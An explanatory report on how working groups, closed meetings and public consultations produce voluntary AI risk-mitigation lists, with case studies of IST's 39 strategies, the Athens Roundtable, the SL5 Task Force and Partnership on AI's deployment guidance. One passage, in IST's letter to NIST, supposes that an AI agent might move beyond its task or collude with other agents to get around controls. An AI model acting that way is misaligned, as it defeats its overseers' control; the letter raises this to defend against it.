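# Working groups and closed-door meetings for agreeing AI risk reduction practices

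## How groups agree on AI safeguards: formats and basic terms

Governments, standards bodies, think tanks and AI companies regularly bring people together to agree on what developers and users of AI should do to reduce its risks. They usually produce a document, such as a list of recommended practices, a code of practice or a framework. Most of these documents have no legal force of their own. A company adopts one because it trusts the people behind it, because a customer or regulator expects it to, or because it helped write the text. The value of a document therefore depends a good deal on how it was produced, and procedures differ widely. Some groups meet in private and publish a few pages afterwards, while others post a draft and take comments from anyone.

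### Mitigations and mitigation lists

A mitigation is a measure meant to make a harm from AI less likely or less severe. Mitigations are also commonly called practices, strategies, actions or safeguards. Examples include testing a model for dangerous abilities before release and protecting employees who report safety problems. The definition comes from general risk analysis, and *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues, 2025) uses nearly the same one.

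A mitigation list is a set of mitigations that a group publishes for others to adopt. Saeri and colleagues, most of whom work at the research group MIT FutureTech, extracted 831 mitigations from 13 widely discussed documents from 2023 to 2025. The shortest document, a Californian bill, yielded 10, and the longest, a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, yielded 203. Seven of the 13 explicitly matched their measures to risks. Four made no such link, so readers have to guess what a given measure is for.

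Vocabulary is another problem. "Red teaming" means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses, but Saeri and colleagues found that people use the term for different methods aimed at different threats, with little agreement on who should do the attacking. Two members of a group can therefore both agree to "red teaming" while having different practices in mind.

### How a working group produces a text

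A multi-stakeholder working group is a standing group, drawn from several sectors, that meets repeatedly to produce a text. NETmundial+10 (2024), an internet governance meeting in São Paulo, drew its participants from government, the private sector, academia, the technical community and civil society (organisations that are neither companies nor government, such as rights groups and unions). The work usually runs like this:

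1. A convener, say a think tank or a ministry, chooses the members.
2. Staff interview the members one by one, or write a background paper on existing proposals.
3. From that material they compile a first list of candidate mitigations.
4. The members discuss the list in meetings or in written comments.
5. The drafter, meaning whoever writes the text and decides which comments to accept, cuts some items, merges others and rewords the disputed ones.
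6. The convener publishes the final text.
7. An acknowledgements page thanks the members, often with a note that their names do not imply endorsement.

Members debate the items at the fourth step, but the steps before and after it also decide much of the outcome. Items on the first list stay unless somebody objects, while a member has to propose any that are missing. Merging items can also weaken a measure without anyone voting against it. If one draft item calls for independent testers before every release and another calls for developers to test regularly, a merged item on "appropriate testing" covers both without requiring either. Outsiders can notice this only if they have the earlier draft.

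The *São Paulo Multistakeholder Guidelines*, which the NETmundial+10 participants adopted for internet and digital policy, set out a more demanding 12-step sequence. Conveners should consult the wider community on the draft and report, with reasons, how they considered each input. The community should have a way to respond to a final text that goes against its interests, and someone should hold those involved in the process to their commitments afterwards. The NETmundial+10 participants also intended the guidelines to help identify processes that are multi-stakeholder in name only.

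### How a public consultation works

A public consultation invites anyone to comment on a question or a draft, usually in writing and by a deadline. In a typical example, the British government's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published *A call for views on the cyber security of AI* in May 2024, which contained a draft voluntary code of practice with 12 principles. Anyone could reply by online survey, post or email until 9 August. The department received 123 responses, about two thirds of them from organisations, and answered them question by question in its *Government response on AI cyber security* in January 2025.

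That reply shows which complaints led to which changes. Respondents objected to the term "data controller" because it already has a meaning in data protection law, so the department replaced it with "data custodian". It added a thirteenth principle on what happens when an organisation retires a model or hands it to someone else. It cut back the requirements on red teaming after some respondents called them too prescriptive. It said it had rejected proposals on ethics, bias and safety because they fell outside the scope of a security code, and had declined to make the code compulsory at once because most respondents had backed the voluntary route.

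Readers can also use published figures to spot where drafters have interpreted responses generously. When asked whether the draft gave enough detail, 45% of 107 respondents said yes, 32% said no and the rest did not know. The UK government called the 45% a majority, although it was less than half, and cited the level of support as a reason not to add detail to the code itself. But the most common remark, even among those who had said yes, was that the code needed more detail or guidance. The department partly addressed this by commissioning a separate implementation guide.

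Much of the process was still not public. The department did not name the respondents in its reply, and it counted a theme as "frequently cited" once 15% of those answering a question had raised it. Some respondents published their own comments. The technology trade association techUK, for example, argued that a code of practice should contain principles or recommendations rather than prescriptive requirements. Outsiders cannot tell how much weight the department gave that submission relative to the other 122. Before publication, officials also held what was in effect a private round of consultation, testing the revised code with what they called "close stakeholders" in industry and government.

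### Closed-door meetings and the Chatham House Rule

A closed-door meeting is by invitation only and leaves no public record of who said what. Many organisers run such meetings under the Chatham House Rule, named after the London think tank where it originated in 1927. Under the Rule, participants "are free to use the information received", but they may not reveal who spoke, which organisation a speaker belongs to, or who else took part. Organisers can apply the Rule to all or part of a meeting.

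The Chatham House Rule is stricter than speaking on the record and looser than speaking off the record, both of which Chatham House's *Code of conduct* also defines. On the record, anyone may quote a speaker by name. Off the record, nobody may publish the information at all. The Rule protects speakers' identities but lets participants share what they heard. If an engineer describes an unreported failure of her company's model, everyone in the room may repeat it, and if only one company could have known about the failure, leaving out the name does little to hide the source.

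Chatham House intends the Rule for people who might otherwise feel constrained by loyalty to an employer, a party or a government. It can exclude people who break the Rule at its own events but accepts no responsibility for events run by others, so compliance at an AI workshop depends on the organiser and on trust. Under guidance that the Ammonia Energy Association reprinted in *Chatham House Rule* (2024), the list of participants should not circulate outside the meeting, but organisers may name speakers when they publicise the meeting.

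### Two published summaries

On 3 December 2024, Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, and the AI Verify Foundation, a Singaporean body that works on AI testing, held a closed workshop in Singapore. Over 20 researchers and professionals from more than six countries attended. They heard presentations on safety testing in different jurisdictions, then split into small groups to discuss how to identify, measure, mitigate and monitor risks. The hosts published a summary without names. They say it reflects "some common views", which does not mean that the participants endorsed all of it.

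The summary attributes views in three ways. The firmest agreement on record is also the most general, that "the participants" recognised an urgent need for a shared understanding of AI's capabilities and risks. "Some participants" wanted early warning systems, including joint model testing. Most of the concrete mitigations are not attributed to anyone, such as the statements that AI companies and risk assessors "should" set thresholds that trigger stronger safeguards and that developers must intervene when a model crosses one. A reader cannot tell whether all 20 people held those views, or three, or only the person who wrote the summary. Concordia AI did record one open disagreement, with no consensus on how to restrict dangerous biological knowledge without hindering useful research. A list of vetted users appears only as one possible approach.

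A second, larger example is the Athens Roundtable on AI and the Rule of Law, a conference series run by The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI governance. Its seventh edition took place in London on 4 December 2025 with about 140 people. The morning was public, and the organiser's *Facing the Stakes of AI Together* (2026) lists speakers from organisations including Anthropic, the European Commission's AI Office and the UK AI Security Institute. Two closed sessions followed in the afternoon. One, on serious AI incidents, had 36 experts from 12 countries. The other, on "red lines" (uses and behaviours of AI that no one should permit), had 76 experts from 16 countries. The organiser calls these groups "curated" and lists the types of institution present, including frontier AI companies, but gives no names or numbers per sector.

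*Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness* is The Future Society's summary of the smaller session. The team transcribed the discussion, removed the names and analysed the transcript with the help of a software platform. The summary says its recommendations "do not represent consensus among participants" but are ideas that gathered "notable support", though it does not specify how much support counts as notable. It recommends that AI companies install circuit breakers, which halt a system when it passes a set risk level, and that legislators make monitoring after release compulsory.

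The participants openly disagreed about planning for incidents. Some wanted companies to do it before any harm had occurred, while others considered such duties burdensome and speculative. Directly after describing this disagreement, The Future Society recommends the first group's position, that legislators require companies to identify plausible incidents before release. It also recommends keeping the reporting of near misses voluntary, which concedes something to the second group. The first group may have been much larger, but the summary gives no figures to show whether it was.

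Drafters can also add material after a meeting. *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026), The Future Society's account of the red lines session, mentions a European Commission investigation into sexualised deepfakes under the heading of red lines that participants discussed. The Commission's press release on the investigation dates from 2026, weeks after the session. Updating a text is acceptable, but the account doesn't show which material came from the discussion and which the drafter added.

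The Cooperative AI Foundation disclosed in *Cooperative AI at the Athens Roundtable 2025* (2025) that it had attended and what it had argued, which allows a partial check of the published recommendations against the discussion. In the incidents session, it urged monitoring of whole networks of interacting AI agents as well as single agents. The published recommendations on incidents do not mention monitoring networks. The other participants may have disagreed or not taken up the idea, or the drafters may have left it out.

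### "Closed" covers several choices

The terms "open" and "closed" cover at least five separate decisions about a process: who may attend, who sees the minutes, who writes, whether the organisers publish names, and whether they publish drafts. The three cases above combine these decisions differently.

| | Singapore workshop | Athens closed sessions | UK call for views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could take part | Invited experts | Invited experts | Anyone |
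| Public record of the input | Short summary | Summary; transcript withheld | Percentages and themes |
| Who wrote the text | The hosts | The organiser | Government officials |
| Names | None | None for the closed sessions | No list of respondents |
| Published draft | None | None | Yes |

A format can also limit who writes the text but make participants' names public. Independent experts wrote the International AI Safety Report, for example, and the Australian government's page on the *International AI safety report 2026* lists Australia's member of the advisory panel and four Australian organisations that contributed.

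### The case for closed doors and the case against

Defenders of closed meetings make three claims, the first of which is that privacy makes people more candid. *Chatham House Rule*, a note by the American think tank Resources for the Future (RFF) on its own events, says that groups learn more candid information, and learn it faster. RFF thinks this matters most to an organisation whose position differs from that of its usual allies. Researchers outside AI have studied whether privacy does improve discussion.

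The second claim for closed meetings is that they let companies share confidential information. Companies hold much of the evidence on how their models fail, and The Future Society says they withhold it because they fear damage to their reputation, legal liability, attention from regulators, and breaching antitrust law by sharing it with competitors. A closed meeting may ease the concern about reputation. The Chatham House Rule does little about the others, since it lets participants use the information and gives no exemption from competition law.

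The formats also differ in speed. The British consultation took more than eight months from call to reply, whereas the Athens sessions lasted an afternoon and the summaries came out two months later. But the consultation produced a revised code and an answer to each set of comments, while the Athens sessions produced ideas that nobody had formally agreed to.

Critics object that whoever draws up the invitation list can decide much of the outcome before anyone speaks. They also worry about company influence. CircleID's *São Paulo Multistakeholder Guidelines* (2024) warns that when trillion-dollar companies and marginalised communities share a table, and nobody addresses the imbalance, the outcome can be superficial or even manipulative. This can happen in open meetings too, but a third complaint is that outsiders cannot check whether it is happening in a closed one. RFF counts it as a benefit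 that participants can learn about an issue "without attracting attention", but this could also benefit lobbyists.

Openness does not prove that a text is good, either. NETmundial+10 had 400 registered participants from 60 countries. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, said of it that inclusiveness and legitimacy are essential but do not by themselves validate an outcome. Both sets of claims need testing against actual cases, and five questions help with that.

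- Who chose the members? An open call with stated criteria is better evidence of balance than a list of sectors, and numbers per sector are better still.
- Who wrote the text, and could the members reject it? Being in the room is a weaker form of agreement than approving the final wording.
- What did the organisers publish? Names, drafts, comments and minutes each allow a different check.
- What changed between the first draft and the last, and at whose request?
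- Who checked afterwards whether anyone acted on it? For the British code, according to techUK's *Government invites views on interventions to secure Artificial Intelligence*, the government planned to monitor uptake and effectiveness and then decide whether regulation was necessary. Companies had reason to take this seriously: as techUK noted in its own response, an earlier voluntary code had turned into legislation because too few firms followed it.

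## The Institute for Security and Technology's list of 39 strategies

The Institute for Security and Technology (IST) is a non-profit think tank in Silicon Valley that brings technology companies and government officials together on security questions. In March 2025 it published 39 "risk mitigation strategies" for organisations that build or use AI. Tkeshelashvili and Saade (2025), in *Navigating AI Compliance, Part 2*, write that a multi-stakeholder working group helped create the strategies and held two closed-door discussions, partly to "agree on the final list". IST also published earlier reports from the same line of work and a letter to the US government about it, so outsiders can trace where much of the content came from, but it is much harder to establish what the members said in the two discussions.

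### The reports on access and the AI lifecycle

The work began with the question of how much access AI developers should give outsiders to their models. In December 2023 IST published Zoë Brammer's *How Does Access Impact Risk?*, which assessed six kinds of risk at seven levels of access. The risks were a race to the bottom (companies cutting corners to release products first), malicious use, capability overhang (abilities a model's developers did not foresee), compliance failure, taking the human out of the loop, and reinforcing bias. Brammer found that the potential for harm generally rises with access.

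IST convened a working group in January 2024 to start a second phase. According to *A Lifecycle Approach to AI Risk Reduction* (Kangeter, 2024), the members agreed to divide both risks and mitigations into "upstream" and "downstream". An upstream risk comes from the way developers build and train a model, and a downstream risk from the way people use it. Upstream mitigations apply to development and training, while downstream mitigations apply to the model's release, other companies' changes to it, the applications built on it and its users.

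A downstream risk can have an upstream mitigation. Malicious use is a downstream risk because it requires a user with bad intentions, but a developer can reduce it upstream by screening the training data. For this reason, one member warned that the terms needed careful handling. The others agreed that the distinction was still worth making because it allows more targeted mitigations. They also thought it might clarify legal liability, because upstream risks are easier for a developer to foresee, which bears on its duty of care. This account of the discussion is less than a page long, but IST published even less about the meetings behind the 2025 list.

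Kangeter then divided the life of an AI system into seven stages, from data collection to maintenance, and assigned mitigations for malicious use to each stage, with a sentence on how each mitigation would reduce the risk. According to the acknowledgements, members do not necessarily endorse everything in the report. The acknowledgements name five people and add that not everyone in the group "could choose to be named openly", which suggests that employers may have prevented some of them. Two of the five had close ties to the project, since Brammer had written the 2023 report and Mariami Tkeshelashvili later co-wrote the next two.

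### From eleven failures to a final list

IST next studied compliance failure, another of Brammer's six risks. In *Navigating AI Compliance, Part 1*, Tkeshelashvili and Saade (2024) define it broadly as a failure to follow laws, official guidance, international norms, technical standards, voluntary commitments or an organisation's own policies. They looked for patterns in eleven cases from other industries: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, the Challenger space shuttle, Lehman Brothers, Cambridge Analytica, Theranos, the Boeing 737 MAX, the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, the Titan submersible, the data breach at the genetic testing firm 23andMe, and the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024.

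From these they derived three types of failure:

- Institutional failures happen when leaders never commit to compliance or set up the policies and roles it needs. FTX, for example, had no board of directors.
- Procedural failures happen when an organisation has policies but its internal procedures and staff training do not match them, as at Chernobyl.
- Performance failures happen when an employee does not follow a process or an automated system malfunctions. A faulty CrowdStrike update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers is the main example.

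The types overlap, and Three Mile Island counts as both procedural and performance.

In an interview about the Institute for Security and Technology's *Navigating AI Compliance* (2024), Tkeshelashvili said that some of its cases were chosen because they were well documented and widely known, and the more recent ones because they offered parallels with current technology. That is a sensible way to choose illustrations but a weak basis for working out which safeguards prevent failure. All eleven cases are failures, and *Navigating AI Compliance* does not compare them with companies that had the same bad habits and came to no harm, or with companies where a safeguard worked.

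For Part 2, Tkeshelashvili and Saade also interviewed over 20 people, including AI lab staff, engineers, lawyers, compliance officers and ethicists. They read existing frameworks, including the EU's AI Act and its data protection law (the GDPR), the G7's Hiroshima Process, and the risk management framework of NIST, the US standards agency. Finally, they drew on the two discussions with the working group.

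Part 1 reports the same number of interviews and discussions, and neither report gives their dates. The group may have met four times, or the same two meetings may have informed both reports. If the meetings were the same, the members agreed on the list before Part 1 came out in December 2024. The authors then kept working on it, as shown by the notes to two of the strategies, which cite a pledge from the Paris AI summit of 11 February 2025.

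Some of the text is older than either report. Strategy 9, on detecting unusual activity in a model, repeats a mitigation from a June 2024 report almost word for word. Strategy 27, on human oversight, opens with most of a sentence from that same report.

Kangeter had recommended legal protection and rewards for whistleblowers at three of the seven stages, but none of the 39 strategies mentions them. Tkeshelashvili and Saade do not explain the omission. It may be because the 2024 report advised policymakers, who can pass such laws, while the 2025 list advises companies. But a company can protect its own staff when they report a problem, and the historical cases give it good reason to. Managers disregarded warnings from engineers before the Challenger launch, and the company behind the Titan submersible allegedly ignored warnings too.

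### What the list contains

The list follows the seven stages of the 2024 report. The first three address only "builders", meaning companies that develop models. The other four also address "users", IST's term for organisations that deploy AI, such as a bank that adds a chatbot to its website.

| Stage | Technical | Policy | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data collection and preprocessing | 3 | 1 | Publish a "data card" describing each model's data sources |
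| Model architecture | 4 | 2 | Set up a compliance team drawn from several departments |
| Model training and evaluation | 6 | 3 | Pay outsiders who find unknown weaknesses |
| Model deployment | 2 | 3 | Make compliance training compulsory for staff |
| Model application | 2 | 1 | Limit how many queries a user can send |
| User interaction | 2 | 3 | Let people opt out of automated decisions |
| Ongoing monitoring and maintenance | 3 | 4 | Specify when and how to shut a system down |
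| Total | 22 | 17 | |

The totals are not exact. Privacy-preserving technologies appear twice, as strategies 2 and 17, and so do watermarks, which mark a text or image as AI-generated, as strategies 15 and 32. The division into technical and policy measures is also a matter of judgement. IST classed human oversight and bug bounties (payments for finding flaws) as policy in June 2024 and as technical in March 2025.

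Tkeshelashvili and Saade single out nine recommendations:

1. Match compliance measures to the stakes of the application.
2. Acknowledge and address acceptable risks.
3. Manage data well and protect privacy.
4. Put strong cybersecurity controls in place.
5. Carry out safety and risk assessments.
6. Train staff in compliance and in how AI works.
7. Be transparent, for example through model cards (short documents on a model's purpose, performance and limits).
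8. Make AI systems easier to explain.
9. Prevent discrimination.

The institute describes these nine as coming from the full list, but most combine several strategies, and the first two do not correspond to any numbered item. It based the choice on "our research and the results of stakeholder engagement" and does not say which members favoured which strategies. The nine do not include independent review, although Part 1 concluded that the historical cases showed a "crucial need" for it.

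The institute accepts that adopting all 39 strategies may not be feasible and tells organisations to select according to their context. This makes sense for a list aimed at both frontier AI labs and local governments, but it means there is no minimum, so a company could adopt three strategies and truthfully say that it uses the list.

Companies don't have to adopt any of the strategies, so Part 2 includes a business case with six benefits, from lower legal risk to greater appeal to investors. It cites the consultancy Bain, which reported that organisations with an effective approach to responsible AI had twice the profit impact from AI of those without one, though well-managed companies may be better at both responsible AI and profiting from AI. The claim that responsible practices attract talented staff rests on the "experiences and observations" of working group members, and is one of the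 few places where a reader can tell what the members contributed.

### Two strategies, from failure to practice

The table in Part 2 shows which of the three types of failure each strategy addresses, but not which historical case it relates to. The lessons in Part 1 make that connection clear for some strategies.

Strategy 36 is to have independent reviewers periodically assess a model's safety, security and performance. It draws on the case of the Titan submersible, which imploded in 2023 and killed all five people on board. OceanGate, the company that ran the vessel, never put it through the standard independent safety review. Tkeshelashvili and Saade concluded that AI builders should work with credible outside organisations that specialise in finding vulnerabilities.

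To follow strategy 36, a company would pick a reviewer, give the reviewer access to the model, agree on what to measure and repeat the exercise at intervals. The strategy leaves the intervals, the measures and the degree of access to the company. It doesn't specify what makes a reviewer independent, whether anyone publishes the findings, or whether a bad result stops a release. It belongs to the last stage, ongoing monitoring, and says only that reviews "could also include" a risk assessment before deployment. OceanGate's error was to carry passengers in a vessel that no independent body had certified. An AI company could make the same error while following strategy 36 if it released a model and hired a consultancy to examine it a year later.

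Strategy 1, on data collection, responds to the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which the firm obtained the personal data of millions of Facebook users through a third-party app, without proper consent, and used it for political advertising. Under the strategy, builders should collect and process personal data only on a valid legal basis, such as explicit consent, which people must be able to withdraw at any time.

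In practice, a company would list every dataset that contains personal information, record the legal basis for each, keep proof of consent and give people a way to withdraw it. A regulator could check all of that. Withdrawal is harder, because deleting someone's records from a dataset does not undo their effect on a model already trained on them. Strategy 1 does not specify whether the company must then retrain the model. It also covers only a company's own data collection, so it would not have prevented Facebook's part in the scandal, which was failing to control what an outside app did with its users' data.

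Strategy 1 is fairly easy to check, mainly because European data protection law already requires much of it. For Strategy 36, the only thing that is easy to check is whether a company commissioned a review.

Anyone can check whether a company follows some of the other strategies, such as publishing a data card or letting people opt out of automated decisions. Checking others, such as encrypting training data or keeping complete logs, requires inside access. A few are almost impossible to fail, such as strategy 25, which suggests that companies "consider creating a decision tree" to help them choose an AI tool. None of the 39 sets a numerical threshold, a deadline or a pass mark. Strategy 11 comes closest by requiring models to pass "certain safety criteria" before deployment, but it leaves the criteria to each company's compliance team.

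A company without an AI policy could use the list as a checklist, but a customer or journalist would have little basis for holding the company to it.

### Who took part and what the record leaves out

Part 2 thanks 14 people for their feedback, guidance and participation in the meetings. Part 1 thanked 12, including ten of the same people, so the two reports name 16 in total. But in a letter to NIST that month, the institute said the group had 20 members, who came from "leading AI labs", other companies, universities and civil society. Even if all 16 people were members, four others are unnamed. They may have asked for anonymity, as some members did in 2024, or contributed too little to be acknowledged.

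Neither report gives anyone's affiliation. Looking up the names would not show whether a person spoke for an employer, or which "leading AI labs" took part. This matters most for strategies that would cost the labs money or restrict them, such as outside review. The soft wording of strategy 36 would look like a concession if five members worked for AI labs and none of them wanted reviews before release to be compulsory, but more like loose drafting if no members worked for labs.

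The notes for Strategy 23, on transparency, cite a paper on reporting flaws in AI systems that Avijit Ghosh co-wrote. Those for Strategy 36 cite an article on independent review that Hadassah Drukarch co-wrote. Both are among the people the Institute thanks. Experts join such groups because they have worked on the subject, so this is not a scandal, but the Institute could have pointed it out.

Tkeshelashvili and Saade report no votes and no disagreements. They don't list the items the group rejected or merged, say how IST chose the members, or include an earlier draft. They also don't give the dates of the two discussions or the number of people at each.

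Part 2 also leaves out the sentence from 2024 saying that members do not necessarily endorse everything. Concordia AI and The Future Society both warned that the summaries of their closed meetings did not represent a consensus. Part 2 has no such warning and says that the group met to agree on the final list, so readers may well assume that all 14 people approved all 39 strategies, though the report never says they did.

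The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation paid for the 2024 report and both parts of *Navigating AI Compliance*, and the Institute for Security and Technology (IST) page *AI Risk Reduction Initiative* names it as the supporter of the wider programme. In June 2024, IST also thanked Google.org, Google's philanthropic arm, for funding its work on AI in cybersecurity. The 2025 acknowledgements name only the McGovern Foundation.

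### What happened to the work afterwards

The first use of the material came before Part 2 was even out. On 14 March 2025 IST sent comments to NIST, which had asked the public for views on its draft guidelines about the misuse of AI models. The institute published the letter as *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025). It draws on four IST reports, including the unpublished Part 2, and makes three main suggestions:

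- NIST should use IST's seven stages in place of the lifecycle model it had taken from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). The OECD's stages overlap, which IST thought would make it harder to attach a mitigation to the right one.
- The guidelines should treat an AI model as a possible insider threat, since a capable AI agent might move beyond its intended task or work with other agents to get around controls.
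- NIST should add a "Practice 6.6" under which companies check how well their measures against misuse work. They would study the misuse that they failed to detect at first and the reasons why mitigations fail.

The letter put the results of a closed process on the public record, where others could read and dispute them, but it did not make the process more visible. Only Steve Kelly, IST's chief trust officer, signed it, so NIST could not tell which of the 20 members supported which suggestion. IST also did not apply the standard in Practice 6.6 to itself, because Part 2 contains no plan for finding out whether anyone adopts the 39 strategies or whether they work.

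IST's other reported success is in South Korea. In July 2025, IST began discussions with the Korean government's AI Safety Institute about that body's AI Risk Map, which sorts risks by cause, stage and actor. A Korean delegation visited Washington that November and proposed joint work on risks to national security. In IST's *Putting Research into Policy Action* (2025), Kelly called this an opportunity "to see our work operationalized within an allied government framework". At that point the two organisations were only exchanging ideas and the map was still unpublished. The announcement does not say that the map uses any of the 39 strategies.

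Neither the announcement nor the initiative's own page names a company that has adopted the list. Adoption would be hard to prove, because many of the strategies describe what leading developers were already doing. A company may publish model cards and limit queries without having heard of IST. The notes to strategy 26, on limiting queries, cite limits that OpenAI and Anthropic already had in place.

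### The SL5 Task Force

In March 2025, the month the list came out, IST also started a much larger group, the SL5 Task Force. It is named after Security Level 5, the highest of five levels of protection against AI model theft that the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, defined in 2024. A company at that level could plausibly withstand a top-priority operation by the most capable states. The task force wants AI labs to have the option of reaching SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to be able to put the protections in place within about six months of deciding to.

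In a May 2025 talk, *Security* (2025), the group's co-leader Lisa Thiergart described "quietly running" it with Philip Reiner, chief executive of the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), and said it had around 40 people. IST's page *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* later put its size at over 50. By March 2026 the technical side alone had 100 members, according to *SL5 Standard for AI Security* by Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026).

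It works in two tracks. Executives from AI labs, data centre operators and chip companies, together with national security officials, set the direction and identify obstacles. Engineers and security researchers develop and test the requirements in five working groups, which cover machines, networks, software, supply chains and personnel. A core team of staff leads the technical work, and the draft standard lists six authors.

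The task force's meetings are closed, as were those behind the list of 39, but it published far more about its contributors and its doubts. Thiergart and colleagues label their draft version 0.1 and thank 19 people who agreed to be named, nearly all listed with a current or former employer. Four of them work at Anthropic, and another is OpenAI's head of security. Others run cloud or security companies, which could gain or lose business depending on what the standard requires, and listing the affiliations lets readers take this into account. Most participants are still anonymous, however, and the draft says that its list of names is incomplete and that contributors do not necessarily endorse all of it.

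The draft also leaves three questions open: whether private companies can vet their staff well enough without government help, whether anyone can reliably detect malicious material in training data, and whether long-distance links between data centres can ever be secure against a hostile state. It invites evidence on all three and says that this may change the requirements. Anyone can respond, but its authors have not set a deadline or promised to publish the comments and their replies, as the British government did for its code on AI security.

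The SL5 draft's requirements are much more specific than anything on the list of 39. Strategy 6 recommends "reliable, robust" security controls. The SL5 draft requires that the protected network have no connection to outside networks, and that traffic between sites pass through two encryption devices from different suppliers, both of which an inspector could check. The draft is more specific partly because it deals with one kind of risk at a handful of companies. It also builds on NIST's existing catalogue of security controls, which gave the engineers precise rules to add to or tighten.

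The task force's work shows early signs of attracting interest. The Institute for Security and Technology's *annual report 2025* mentions encouragement from the security chief of an AI lab, without naming the person or the lab. *AI Integrity* (2026), a policy paper on hidden tampering with AI models, cites the work as a step towards a full security framework and recommends that NIST write voluntary standards based on RAND's levels. The research training programme MATS lists the group's current projects in *Lisa Thiergart, Luis Cosio, Guy (SL5 Task Force)*. They include a further version of the standard and work with NIST and AI labs on voluntary industry standards.

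None of this commits a lab to anything. Version 0.1 concentrates on measures that take years to prepare, such as secure buildings and specialised chips, so a lab aiming to meet the 2028 or 2029 target will have to start spending on them well before then.

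## Partnership on AI's deployment guidance: a working group followed by public comment

Partnership on AI (PAI) is a non-profit in San Francisco whose partners include many of the largest AI developers, along with universities, news organisations and rights groups. In October 2023 it published recommended practices for companies that build and release AI models. Like the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), PAI used a working group to help prepare the text, but it listed the members with their employers and gave the public almost twelve weeks to comment.

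### Who funds and governs PAI

Apple, Amazon, Meta, Google and its subsidiary DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft gave Partnership on AI (PAI) multi-year grants at the start, according to PAI's *Transparency and Governance*. Companies still provided 53% of its revenue in 2025, and philanthropic donors gave the other 47%. PAI's annual report for 2025 lists about 140 partners, most of which are not companies. They include the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), UNICEF, the BBC, Chatham House, Concordia AI and The Future Society. Any organisation can apply to join, subject to the board's approval, and companies that join make a yearly contribution.

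PAI has three rules to limit its funders' influence. Money from companies goes to general running costs, so a company cannot pay for a particular project or finding, although it can still stop giving if it dislikes PAI's work. The board must have equal numbers of directors from companies and non-profits. Directors oversee the organisation and approve its strategy but do not decide the content of individual projects.

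### The steering committee and the working group

PAI formed a Safety Critical AI Steering Committee in December 2022. Its members came from the ACLU, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, IBM, Meta, the philanthropic firm Omidyar Network and several research institutes, according to Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Safety and Responsibility*. PAI then called the planned practices "Shared Protocols" and hoped they would help turn the promises AI companies had just made to the White House into working safeguards.

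The drafting formally began in April 2023 with a workshop that IBM co-hosted, and continued over the summer in meetings with the working group. People from more than 40 institutions took part at some stage. Partnership on AI's *PAI's Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment*, the website that hosts the result, names 15 members of the working group:

- Eight worked for companies: Anthropic, Apple, Google, Google DeepMind, IBM, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.
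- Five worked for research or policy organisations: the Ada Lovelace Institute, the Alan Turing Institute, the Berkeley Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity, the Centre for the Governance of AI and The Future Society.
- Two worked for PAI, including Madhulika Srikumar, who led the project.

The companies therefore had eight of the 13 outside members. The rule on equal numbers applies to PAI's board but evidently not to its working groups. The ACLU had someone on the steering committee, but no rights group, union or consumer organisation had a seat in the working group. Apple's member, Jerremy Holland, also chaired PAI's board. He may have contributed only as Apple's expert, but his membership fits poorly with the rule that keeps directors out of the content of projects.

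Outsiders can make these observations only because PAI published the contributors' names and employers, which IST did not do for its list of 39 strategies. PAI says the text does not represent the views of individual contributors or their organisations. The first public version dates from October 2023, so readers cannot see what the group added or cut before then.

### How a company uses the guidance

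A company answers three questions on the website. The first is how capable its model is:

- "Specialized Narrow Purpose" covers models for a single well-defined task, such as generating music.
- "Advanced Narrow and General Purpose" covers chatbots, image generators and scientific models that someone could misuse.
- "Paradigm-shifting or Frontier" covers models well beyond the current state of the art.

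A company that is unsure should choose the higher level.

The second question is how the company will release the model. With open access, anyone can download the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, and use them to run or alter it. With restricted access, customers use the model through the company's own service without having a copy of it. The other two options are closed development, in which almost nobody outside the company has access, and a research release. The third question is whether the release is a major update to an existing model. If it is, PAI advises the company to go through the relevant practices again.

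The website then displays up to 22 guidelines, depending on the answers. Each has "baseline" practices, which PAI calls suggested minimums, and most also have "recommended" practices for companies willing to do more. A frontier model under closed development, for example, gets eight guidelines, and the same model with restricted access gets all 22. For a frontier model with open weights, PAI gives no list and instead advises companies to begin with restricted access and a staged release, and to consider opening the model later.

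### A frontier model with restricted release

Suppose a company has trained a model that can carry out commands on a user's computer and plans to sell online access to it. Acting directly in the real world is one of PAI's four signs of a frontier model, and a model needs only one of them to qualify as frontier on the website. The company chooses "frontier" and "restricted" and receives the full set of guidelines, shown here with one shortened minimum practice for each.

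| Guideline | Example of a minimum practice |
|---|---|
| **Research and development** | |
| 1. Scan for new risks | Test for dangerous abilities, such as persuasion |
| 2. Develop in steps | Start with a smaller model and fix problems before scaling up |
| 3. Find security weaknesses | Try to break in before release |
| 4. Write a "pre-systems card" | Set out testing and safety plans before research begins |
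| 5. Set up risk management | Define when a model should not be released |
| **Before release** | |
| 6. Evaluate internally | Use reviewers from several disciplines |
| 7. Allow external evaluation | Give outside researchers enough access, computing power and time |
| 8. Red-team the model | Commission independent experts |
| 9. Report publicly | Publish a "key ingredient list", which can cover computing power and training data |
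| 10. Inform other developers | Document suitable uses and limits |
| 11. Restrict unsafe uses | Check customers' identity or eligibility and filter content |
| **After release** | |
| 12. Monitor the model | Watch for misuse and unintended uses |
| 13. Report incidents | Give staff and outsiders a way to report problems |
| 14. Plan for withdrawal | Set criteria for restricting, suspending or retiring the model |
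| 15. Develop reporting standards | Join efforts to agree on them |
| **Effects on society** | |
| 16. Support outside inspection | Be open enough for academics and civil society to audit model and data |
| 17. Treat data workers fairly | Pay above the local living wage |
| 18. Protect human rights | Assess the impact before release |
| 19. Collect feedback | Give developers and users clear channels |
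| 20. Measure environmental impact | Report energy use and emissions |
| 21. Disclose synthetic content | Provide ways to label AI-generated media |
| 22. Disclose severe risks to jobs | Set a threshold for disclosure with affected communities |

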